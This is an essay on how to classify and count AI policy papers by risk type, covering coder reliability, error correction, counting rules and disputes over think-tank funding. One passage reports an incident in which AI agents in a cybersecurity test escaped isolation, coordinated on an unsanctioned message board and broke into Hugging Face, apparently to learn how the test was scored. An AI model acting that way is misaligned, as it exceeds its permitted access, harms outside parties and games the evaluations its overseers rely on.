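Political scientists study how people talk about the same material. Securitisation means turning a subject into a security matter, usually by presenting it as a threat to survival. This can justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. In securitisation theory, the "referent object" is whatever needs protection, usually a nation. When speakers present a danger to all of humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritisation.

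*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and distinguishes three styles of argument. The threat style names an enemy and demands urgent action. The risk style describes conditions that could lead to harm and recommends precautions. The normal politics style treats AI as an ordinary policy issue that involves trade-offs.

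The study found large differences between official documents. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence referred to China 696 times, and 10.67% of its coded passages concerned militarisation, compared with 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34% of coded passages in the Commission's report and 20.32% in the order. Most of the technical organisations wrote about humanity as a whole. These percentages measure vocabulary in a small, hand-picked set of texts, few of them from think tanks.

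The referent object maps fairly well onto the four categories. Papers about protecting the nation belong mostly under national security, and papers about protecting humanity belong mostly under frontier catastrophic risk. The categories don't capture the style of argument, so a call for emergency powers against China and a proposal for routine security audits would both count as national security, although they would lead to very different policies. Present harms and competitiveness have no fixed place in the scheme, since a paper can discuss either in any of the three styles.

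Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also explain why risks to a nation and risks to humanity overlap so much. A state might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology to protect its own citizens, and make every other country safer too. It might force companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also help keep the models from terrorists. But fear of a rival can also push states to develop AI faster and less carefully. The effect on humanity depends more on how a government frames the threat and what it then does than on whom it set out to protect. This is another reason to record the recommended policy alongside the harm.

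### How 2026 unsettled the old rules

Timing used to look like a simple way to separate present harms from frontier catastrophic risk. Participants in the debate often treated the former as near-term and the latter as long-term. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of Aidan Gomez, who criticised the focus of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used "existential threats" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones.

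In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

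A paper on this incident is hard to classify by timing. The damage has already happened, so the paper can't be only about the future, but present harms come from AI systems in use, and these agents were being tested. The MIT scheme has a similar difficulty, because a test may come before deployment even when it harms an outside company. The break-in was not catastrophic in scale, but its cause was exactly what researchers on loss of control had worried about, though it did not involve the irreversible loss in the definition FAS uses. The incident can also be a security topic. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from the university's institute for international studies, raised it with the heads of national security policy at the two companies.

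The best solution is to classify the paper by the harm it is meant to prevent, regardless of the date of its evidence. If it uses the break-in to argue that more capable agents could escape control and do far worse, it belongs under frontier catastrophic risk. If it calls for compensation for companies that AI agents have hacked, it belongs under present harms, though many papers will do both.

The second change affects vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Before the order, "superintelligence" was a fairly good sign of a paper on catastrophic risk, because it meant AI far more capable than people, as it still does in *Converging Risks*. Now a paper on software that processes tax refunds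 may contain the term because it quotes an agency. A keyword search covering periods before and after the order could show a sudden rise in concern about catastrophe when only the official term had changed. The two-word spelling helps to tell the meanings apart, but only as long as authors use it consistently.

The word "safety" is an unreliable marker of a paper's category. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a "Catastrophic Conception" of the field, in which AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. Many other writers use the word for any harm. FAS finds at least three ideas behind it: preventing accidents, stopping attackers and controlling AI systems with aims of their own. Remler adds that a 2025 Chinese government framework lists challenges to the existing social order among its safety risks. A coder therefore has to check how each paper uses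 the word.

### Whether the categories presuppose a rivalry

Critics can object that these categories build in a conclusion, because separating present harms from frontier catastrophic risk makes every paper on the second seem to come at the expense of work on the first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records a version of the Distraction Argument against talk of existential risk. It also records two speakers who argued that if the danger is centuries away, people alive then will be better placed to deal with it, and severe problems today should come first. This second argument depends on the danger being distant, so it weakens as incidents like the one at Hugging Face accumulate.

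The objection has some force against single-label coding. A report on AI in policing might document wrongful arrests and also warn that officials are handing too many decisions to machines. A coder who must choose one label has to leave out one of these concerns, even if the report presents them as a single problem. Ulnicane found that AI policy documents often combine aims that scholars treat as competing. They promise both economic growth and help with social problems without addressing whether the two are compatible.

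Multi-label coding answers this part of the objection because it records both concerns without ranking them. It needs a threshold, or coders will add a label for every passing mention. A reasonable threshold is that the paper argues for a concern at length or makes a recommendation about it.

Two labels show only that a paper discusses both concerns. A paper which argues that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination could get the same two labels as one which argues that independent testing would reduce both dangers. It would therefore be wrong to count paired labels as evidence of harmony, or single labels as evidence of conflict. A researcher who wants to study the rivalry needs another field, in which the coder records whether the paper presents the two concerns as competing, compatible or unconnected.

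## How labelling errors and counting rules change the shares

Two researchers who apply the same codebook to the same papers can still publish different shares. Coders make mistakes, and researchers may choose different rules for how much a paper must say about a danger to get a label, and for whether every paper counts equally. Labelling errors and counting rules both distort small categories most, and frontier catastrophic risk is probably a small category in any set of papers from established institutes.

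### The MIT and CSET mapping

The closest tested method classifies government documents rather than think-tank papers. The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), CSET's collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. In October 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues announced in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that researchers from MIT and CSET had used a language model to classify more than 950 of these documents, partly by which of the 24 risk subdomains in MIT's AI Risk Repository they covered. An April 2026 update, which CSET announced under the same title, raised the number to over 1,000.

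Most of the documents come from the US federal government, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the overwhelming majority as binding law. The results therefore describe what American legislators and officials have written or proposed, not what RAND or Brookings publishes. A law may also impose a duty in two sentences without explaining the danger behind it, while a think-tank paper may spend thirty pages on the danger. A researcher could use the method on think-tank papers but would have to measure its errors again.

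Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took the results for 684 federal documents and set out the rating scale. For each of the 24 risks, a document gets one of three scores:

- 1 (none): the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 (minimal): it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures against it.
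- 3 (good): it describes measures against the risk with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven summarises the April update in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. It reports that this scale replaced a five-point one because it was more reliable, and that the team changed the model's instructions to make its scores less overconfident. If so, differences between the October and April results may come from the method as well as from new documents.

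Before the main run, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents from several American jurisdictions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, and the team used it to classify the remaining documents. Neither CSET's announcement nor the paper by Hung and colleagues gives a figure for how closely the model and the reviewers agreed, so the ranking doesn't show whether the model's work was excellent or mediocre.

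Six documents are also too few to test the labelling of rarer risks. Only 38 of the 684 federal documents (5.6%) mention the risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones. If the team had drawn its six at random from all 684, there would have been a 71% chance that none mentioned this risk.

In October 2025, the most covered risks were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's later ranking puts security vulnerabilities first and governance failure second, followed by unreliable systems, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The same three risks are still at the bottom, along with concentration of power and environmental harm.

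The high rank of governance failure, the risk that oversight fails to keep up with AI, is almost certainly wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns in a note that the model did not apply the term accurately enough to show that this risk is among the most covered. The model tended to assign this label wherever a document used the language of governance, which nearly all laws do. A bill that sets up an oversight board, for example, addresses governance failure only if it deals with how such oversight might fail.

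The scoring rules in Hung and colleagues' paper state this distinction, but the model still found governance failure in 267 of the 684 documents (39%). It gave 107 of them the top score, more than for any other risk. Evidently, a model may not follow a rule even when it is clearly written. In a count of think-tank papers, the same kind of mistake might put every report that mentions the Pentagon under national security.

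### Agreement between coders

Researchers usually check labels by having two coders work separately and measuring how often they agree. When a category is rare, percentage agreement overstates how reliable the coders are, because they also agree on every paper that neither puts in the category.

Suppose two people read the same 100 reports and each labels five as frontier catastrophic risk, with three reports in common. They agree on 96 of the 100 reports, but on only three of the seven that either of them gave that label.

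Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each applied a label to a random 5% of the reports would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Observed agreement in this example is 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

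Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently, so a rare category lowers the score much less. For the same two coders and the same 100 reports, it is about 0.96. A researcher could make the coders' agreement look middling or nearly perfect just by choosing the measure, which is a reason to publish the underlying counts.

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports AC1 for the archive's own labels. Human annotators assign these labels, using 77 codes for risks, harms, policy tools and other features. One annotator reads the whole document and a second reviews the result. To test the process, the team gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. AC1 averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.43 to 1 across codes. Annotators applied about ten of the 77 codes to a typical document, so most decisions were "no",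 and kappa might well have been lower for the same data.

This test is more careful than the one on six documents. But it covers AGORA's 77 codes, not the 24 MIT risks, so it doesn't show that the language model classified those risks correctly.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used the 24 MIT risks. Its human coders, who judged single passages, agreed at a kappa between 0.43 and 0.72. Coders have far more to disagree about in a whole think-tank report, especially at the border between national security and frontier catastrophic risk, where one weapon can fit both definitions. This disagreement also limits what we can learn by testing a model against people. If two careful readers often differ, a model's label that differs from one reader's may not be wrong.

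Rare categories are also sensitive to small changes in coding. If five of 100 reports concern catastrophic risk and a coder reclassifies two borderline reports into that category, its share rises from 5% to 7%, an increase of two-fifths. Adding two reports to a category of 40 would raise its share from 40% to 42%, which few readers would notice.

### How errors inflate a rare category

Coders can agree and both be wrong. To measure accuracy, a researcher compares the labels with a reference set that experts have classified with great care, and calculates two rates for each category. Sensitivity is the proportion of papers truly in the category that the coder puts there. Specificity is the proportion of papers truly outside the category that the coder keeps out of it. If p is the true share, then:

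observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The product p × sensitivity is the share of papers that the coder correctly places in the category. The rest of the right-hand side is the share that the coder places there by mistake.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 papers (5%) concern frontier catastrophic risk. A coder with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly label 90 of those 100 papers and mistakenly label 95 of the other 1,900. The resulting count would be 185 papers, or 9.25%, which is nearly double the true share, and more than half of the labelled papers would be errors.

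Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a coder identifies a rare category. With these error rates, the coder classifies 94.75% of the 2,000 papers correctly, but a coder who never used the label would get 95% right.

The same coder would do little damage to a common one, as these calculations show:

| True share | Share the count shows | Labels that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 85% |
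| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 40% | 39% | 8% |
| 60% | 56% | 4% |

When a category is rare, the coder can wrongly include far more papers than they can miss. Errors therefore raise the shares of small categories and slightly lower those of large ones, so the four shares look more alike than they are.

Errors also distort trends. If the true share doubled from 5% to 10%, this coder would report a rise from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of less than half. Improving the coder can also create a false trend. If the true share stays at 5% while a better model raises specificity from 95% to 98%, the observed share drops from 9.25% to 6.4%, and a reader might think that institutes had become less interested in catastrophic risk.

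### Correcting the count

If the researcher knows both rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true share:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

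In practice, the researcher has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the 95% specificity comes from 200 hand-checked papers outside the category, 190 of which the coder labelled correctly. With a sample of that size, the real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. Even with sensitivity fixed at 90%, those two values give corrected shares of 0.3% and 7.2%. The correction removes the bias but leaves much uncertainty, so publishing 5% without a range would be misleading.

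Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a random sample of 200 papers would contain only about ten on catastrophic risk. Researchers can address this by deliberately adding likely examples to the reference set, provided they calculate the two rates separately.

For a rare category, it is often better to read every paper that the model labels. In the example, a person would check 185 papers, remove the 95 mistakes and keep 90. The model also missed ten papers among the other 1,815, and a random sample of that group would give a rough estimate of the number missed. The final figure would be near 5%, without depending on a fragile estimate of specificity. *Unmitigated?* used a similar check, in which a person reviewed all of the model's labels for each company and risk, using the supporting quotation and the original documents. This takes much more work for a category that covers half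 the papers, but errors matter less there.

Borrowing error rates from another study would take much less work, and two studies have published results for the seven broad domains of the MIT scheme. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared labels from the language model GPT-4o with researchers' hand labels for 300 harms reported in the news. The model's F1 score was 0.90. F1 combines sensitivity with the proportion of labels that are correct, and here it is averaged across the domains, with each counting equally.

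*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a test on the Repository in which a language model put 83% of the risks in the right domain. It wrongly put 32 risks under malicious actors and misuse, its largest group of mistakes, and another 22 under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Those domains are the nearest MIT equivalents of national security and frontier catastrophic risk, so the errors were concentrated near the boundary that matters most here. One risk concerned an ideal system that people use for a purpose its creators did not intend. The model classified this as misuse, as many people would, but the Repository classifies it as a matter of system safety.

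Neither study provides the numbers needed to correct a count of policy papers. A researcher can't calculate the specificity for any one domain from an accuracy of 83% across seven. The texts were also short descriptions of single risks or harms, whereas a policy report may discuss five dangers and recommend action on two. Error rates may vary even among think-tank papers. A model would probably mislabel CNAS reports on Chinese AI as being about catastrophe more often than Brookings reports on schools, so an error rate measured on a mix of the two could mislead anyone comparing the institutes.

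### How much a paper must say about a risk

Even a coder who made no errors would need a rule for how prominent a concern must be to count. In a hypothetical set of 100 correctly labelled reports, eight are mainly about frontier catastrophic risk, another 12 could reasonably belong to that category or to national security, 20 mention catastrophe in passing, and 60 don't mention it.

| Rule | Reports counted | Share |
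|---|---|---|
| Clearly the main subject | 8 | 8% |
| Main subject, including the 12 arguable reports | 20 | 20% |
| Any mention | 40 | 40% |

Two people could count the same think-tank research correctly and report that 8% or 40% of it deals with catastrophic risk, depending on how strict their counting rule is. An advocate who thinks the subject is neglected will prefer the strict rule, which gives the lower share, and one who thinks it crowds out work on present harms will prefer the loose rule. It is safest to choose the rule before seeing the results.

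The share also depends on whether the total counts reports or labels. If coders give the 100 reports 180 labels, the 40 labels for catastrophic risk are 22% of the total. The Stanford count also produced different shares for labels and papers. A researcher could instead divide each paper equally among its labels so that every paper counts once. If the researcher treats each of the 12 arguable reports as half national security and ignores passing mentions, the share is 14%.

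Hung and colleagues' mapping of federal documents shows how much the threshold matters in real data. The table gives results for seven of the 24 risks, with shares of the 684 documents.

| Risk | Any mention | Good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) |
| Governance failure | 267 (39.0%) | 107 (15.6%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 (6.0%) |
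| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.9%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (7.0%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (5.4%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) |

The share of documents counted as covering dangerous capabilities falls by two-thirds when they must describe actual measures against them. Requiring this good coverage, rather than any mention, also changes the order of the risks. About twice as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention dangerous capabilities, but the two are practically level on good coverage. Cyberattacks and weapons rank below dangerous capabilities on mentions but above them on good coverage.

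Shares of labels depend less on the threshold than shares of documents do. The counts for all 24 risks add up to 2,628 mentions, or 3.8 per document, and 796 cases of good coverage. Dangerous capabilities account for 4.7% of the mentions and 5.0% of the cases of good coverage. This share hardly changes because the stricter threshold removes labels from most other risks at about the same rate. Shares of labels may therefore be better for comparing a risk's prominence with that of other risks, while shares of documents are better for finding out how many authors took up the risk at all.

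A less strict threshold changes the shares less. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) covers companies' annual reports, and its classifier grades each AI risk by how explicitly the passage describes it. In 2025, 41.2% of reports had some risk label, but only 30.3% had an explicit one. The gap is smaller than in the federal documents partly because a company can describe a risk explicitly without proposing any action on it.

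Counting policy papers only if they recommend a way to reduce the risk would be too strict. That rule would exclude a paper that analyses at length how people might lose control of AI but recommends only more funding for research in general. Coders who accept either a sustained argument or a recommendation should record which they found, so that readers can also apply the stricter rule.

### How much each paper counts

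Most counts give every paper equal weight, so the institutes that publish the most papers can dominate the result. Suppose three institutes wrote the 100 imaginary reports, including the eight mainly about catastrophic risk.

| Institute | Reports | On catastrophic risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All reports pooled | 100 | 8 | 8% |
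| Average of the three shares | | | 21% |

The pooled share of 8% is the chance that a report picked at random is mainly about catastrophic risk. The average of 21% gives each institute equal weight, even though A writes eight times as much as C. The pooled figure is usually better for estimating what officials are likely to come across. The average is more useful for studying how institutes set their agendas, but one small specialist institute can dominate it. Without C, the average would fall to about 6% and the pooled share to about 3%.

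The median institute's share, 10%, is less affected by specialist institutes. With only three institutes, the median is just B's share, but with thirty it would reasonably summarise what a typical institute does.

Weighting reports by length would change the result again. If the eight reports average 50 pages and the other 92 average 20, catastrophic risk takes up 18% of the pages, assuming the eight discuss nothing else. Pages may be a better measure of effort than the number of reports, though some institutes pad their reports with photographs and appendices.

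Joint papers need a counting rule too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It divided each paper among institutions in proportion to their authors, so a company with two of four authors got half a paper. This cut the universities' total from 6,104 papers to 3,578 and the companies' from 2,157 to 1,527. The companies' share of the combined total rose from 26% to 30% because their papers had fewer outside authors on average. Under the same rule, two think tanks with equal numbers of authors on a joint report would get half each.

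The rule for what counts as one document can change the shares just as much. AGORA splits large laws that are mostly about other things, such as America's annual defence authorisation act, into separate entries for their AI provisions. This makes sense for people searching the archive, but it means one defence law can count many times. It may help explain why 415 of the 684 federal documents mention the national security sector. A think tank that posts each chapter of a book as a separate web page creates the same problem.

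Some researchers average scores instead of counting documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores how well various instruments cover each type of risk. The highest average was 1.04, barely more than a mention, and it went to alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want and stay under their control. In the federal documents, by contrast, AI pursuing its own goals is one of the less common risks. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference, since the instruments include company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which scored 2.3 on alignment. Averaging adds to the difference, because a few detailed documents can raise the mean even when most of the others ignore the risk. Neither result shows how much attention policymakers in general give the risk.

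Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their counts give a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action, and suggest that future work could weight documents by significance. Weighting think-tank publications by citations or downloads would favour famous institutes, so it seems better to publish the equal-weight result first and any judgement of quality separately.

### What a trustworthy count would publish

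The codebook should include borderline examples and the coders' decisions on them, because definitions alone leave too many cases undecided. If a language model does the coding, readers also need its exact version and instructions. AGORA publishes its codebook and screening instructions, so outsiders can dispute particular rules.

Printed definitions also let readers catch mistakes. In an appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper, the descriptions of two risks are swapped, so the entry for fraud and scams describes weapons and the entry for cyberattacks and weapons describes fraud. This is probably only an error in preparing the table, but if the model had used the swapped text, the number of documents that mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm would be 160 instead of 112.

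The labelled data should have a row for each paper, with its title, institute, date and length, and the labels each coder gave before any discussion. A short quotation supporting each label would also help, and the model in *Unmitigated?* had to provide one. A reader who disagrees with how chip export controls were labelled can then change those labels and recalculate the shares.

The file should also state what each total includes. Strauss and colleagues count 9,439 generative AI papers in their study, of which 1,178 concern safety and reliability. But their table of "all" generative AI papers adds up to 8,261, which is exactly 1,178 fewer. The safety papers make up 14.3% of the research if the 8,261 includes them and 12.5% if it doesn't.

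Error rates should be measured on think-tank papers, with sensitivity and specificity reported for each category, along with the number of papers behind each rate. The federal mapping is weakest here. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has evaluated the classifications for reliability, but that a systematic validation study is still under way and users should treat the patterns as indicative. Hung and colleagues leave accounting for label uncertainty in their results to future work. The mapping is good enough to show that federal documents mention security flaws far more often than the welfare of AI systems, but it can't settle whether dangerous capabilities get more attention than cyberattacks and weapons, where the gap is 11 documents out of 684.

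Studies should publish a range of shares instead of a single headline figure. For the imaginary reports, this would mean giving 8%, 20% and 40% with the rule for each, along with the 21% average across institutes. Hung and colleagues make part of this possible by printing the number of documents at each of the three scores. Readers could then see whether a category's rank depends on the rule, as it does if the category moves from last to second. They can be fairly confident that a category is small if it ranks last under every rule.

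Language models change quickly, which can distort a count that runs for several years. If a researcher labels 2025 papers with one model and 2027 papers with its successor, a change in the shares may reflect the difference between the models. The researcher should also relabel the 2025 papers with the newer model and publish both sets of results.

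## Whether funding changes what think tanks write

Even a perfect count of policy papers would not explain why institutes wrote them. Critics of Coefficient Giving say its money has pushed Washington towards worrying about AI catastrophe, and critics of arms makers and technology companies make similar charges about those companies' money. Nobody seems to have tested either charge on think tanks' AI papers. The available evidence is journalism, the replies to it, and research on funding in climate change, nuclear weapons and health. That research shows that funding and subject matter are often correlated, but it offers much weaker evidence about which causes which.

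### Four routes from money to papers

A funder's concerns and an institute's publications can come to match in four ways, and each would show up differently in the shares.

| Route | What happens | Likely trace in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder picks institutes that already agree with it | Grantees differ from other institutes before the grant, and their own shares don't change after it |
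| Expansion | The money pays for more work on a topic | The topic's count and share rise after the grant |
| Avoidance | Authors stay away from subjects or criticism that might offend a donor | Some papers never appear, and the shares may hardly move |
| Steering | A donor gets an institute to change its conclusions | None, if the subject stays the same |

If the chosen institute grows, selection can raise a risk's share of all papers without changing any researcher's views. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist institute writes ten papers a year, eight of them on frontier catastrophic risk, while all other institutes together write 190, ten of them on that risk. The overall share is 9%. If a grant then lets the specialist publish 30 papers, 24 of them on catastrophic risk, the overall share rises to 15%, although the specialist's own share is still 80%.

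Avoidance and steering are harder to detect. Coders cannot record a paper that a researcher decided not to write, and the four categories give the same label to papers for and against licensing AI developers. To look for steering, coders would have to record what each paper recommends and compare institutes that write about the same subject.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) is the best-known version of the charge against Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It reported that the funder was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow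 working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at RAND and CSET, and Politico treated Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS as part of the same network.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also feared that a licensing system for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competition. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that critics of today's systems may get only one chance. He thought the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built influence in Washington with "the same playbook".

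The article's most specific evidence about a think tank is an email that the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND. He sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. He also said that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, so a count of RAND's publications would miss it. The timing suggests that Open Philanthropy chose to fund people who already held such views more than it changed what they wrote, because Alstott had probably formed his views before the money arrived.

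Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. He called the idea of a financial motive misguided and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. He also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing Horizon's fellows.

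Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.* describes Horizon's purpose as bringing technical expertise into public service, and mentions Brookings as another host.

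The institutes defended their independence. RAND said strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI already causes. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission.

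These replies are mostly denials of steering, for which Politico had little evidence, but they don't rule out selection or expansion. An institute can control everything it publishes and still write more about a subject because someone pays for it. Levine's point about grantees who don't share the funder's concerns is more useful, because a researcher could check it by coding the grantees' papers.

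The subject of the fellows' work is also less clear than the charge implies. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The House Science Committee said its fellow served priorities including innovation and American competitiveness.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Two months later, Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) said that the reporter Brendan Bordelon had found signs of RAND's influence on President Biden's executive order on AI, which had introduced reporting requirements for AI developers. It also reported concern inside RAND. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) repeated the claim of influence and included part of RAND's reply, that it exists to study important topics and share what it learns.

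The disagreement is partly about what counts as ordinary advice. Liberty Nation, a partisan website, quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that helping an administration draft its own priorities is technical assistance. But the researcher thought RAND had become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key provisions.

A letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024) alleges that RAND had an outsized role in Biden's order, especially in the section on AI safety. According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both sides therefore accept that RAND contributed but dispute how much.

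None of this shows that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice. Matheny, who decided how to spend the gifts, had been concerned with the security implications of advanced AI for years. RAND might have recommended the same provisions without the gifts, though perhaps with fewer staff to work on them.

### The Washington Examiner's reports

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Under a federal law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan became a main architect of the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits.

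Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules, had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The newspaper acknowledged that the ties did not prove that CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. This kind of selection can still give wealthy donors more influence, because the people they agree with get more opportunities to be heard.

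An earlier Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, says that many effective altruists support chip export controls. This makes the charges harder to test by measuring the share of papers on each risk, because the critics in Politico accused the network of promoting fears of catastrophe, but many coders would label export controls against China as national security.

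The newspaper has also covered organisations other than think tanks. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back groups that warn about AI's possible harms. This backing is not evidence that the warnings changed because of it.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* comes closer to claiming that funding affects content. It notes that the news outlet The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, and lists critical pieces on AI that the outlet published afterward. A few headlines from after the grant can't show that the grant changed the outlet's coverage. One of the pieces called for the right to sue AI companies, which would be surprising if the money was meant to protect those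 companies.

### Industry and defence money

Companies have at least as obvious a motive to fund favourable research. An arms maker might want more papers on the need for military AI, and a technology company might prefer papers on American competitiveness to papers on biased software. The same four routes and the same standard of evidence apply.

In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) found that the media relied disproportionately on think tanks with defence funding for commentary on American arms and the war in Ukraine. These think tanks regularly supported policies that would benefit their funders, without disclosing the apparent conflict. Freeman found a clear correlation between funding and recommendations but did not try to show that one caused the other. The Quincy Institute, which published the brief, also has a stake in the debate because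 it argues for a more restrained American foreign policy.

A 2021 article in Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, says nobody knows how the millions that think tanks received from the nuclear weapons industry influenced their work, partly because few institutes disclose who paid for a particular programme or report.

Some industry-funded institutes do publish that information. Giorgio Monti, a competition scholar and a fellow of the Center for Regulation in Europe, told ProMarket that the centre lists the funders of each project and gives sponsors its independence policy before they sign up. Such a policy may prevent steering, but like RAND's guidelines, it does not address selection or expansion.

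Either set of critics would have difficulty using CNAS as evidence. It has taken money from arms makers, technology companies and Coefficient Giving, and it worked only on national security before Coefficient Giving first funded it. Its high share of national-security papers is therefore almost no evidence of which donor, if any, had an effect.

### What researchers have measured in other fields

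AI policy lacks a study of whether funding changes what think tanks write. The closest is a study of climate change by the sociologist Justin Farrell, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016). Farrell collected 40,785 texts, totalling more than 39 million words, that 164 organisations sceptical of climate science produced between 1993 and 2013. He used software to sort the texts into topics by finding words that tended to occur together. According to DeSmog, a website critical of climate scepticism, 84 of the organisations had taken money from ExxonMobil or from groups linked to the Koch brothers.

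Organisations with this funding wrote more about the benefits of carbon dioxide and about climate change as a natural long-term cycle. Their attention to these topics grew after about 2007, while other organisations' attention did not. Philanthropy Daily quotes Farrell's finding that temperature trends and energy production followed a similar pattern. But DeSmog's *Chart Shows Why 'CO2 is Good' For Climate Science Denial Groups* (2016) notes a topic on which funding seemed to make no difference.

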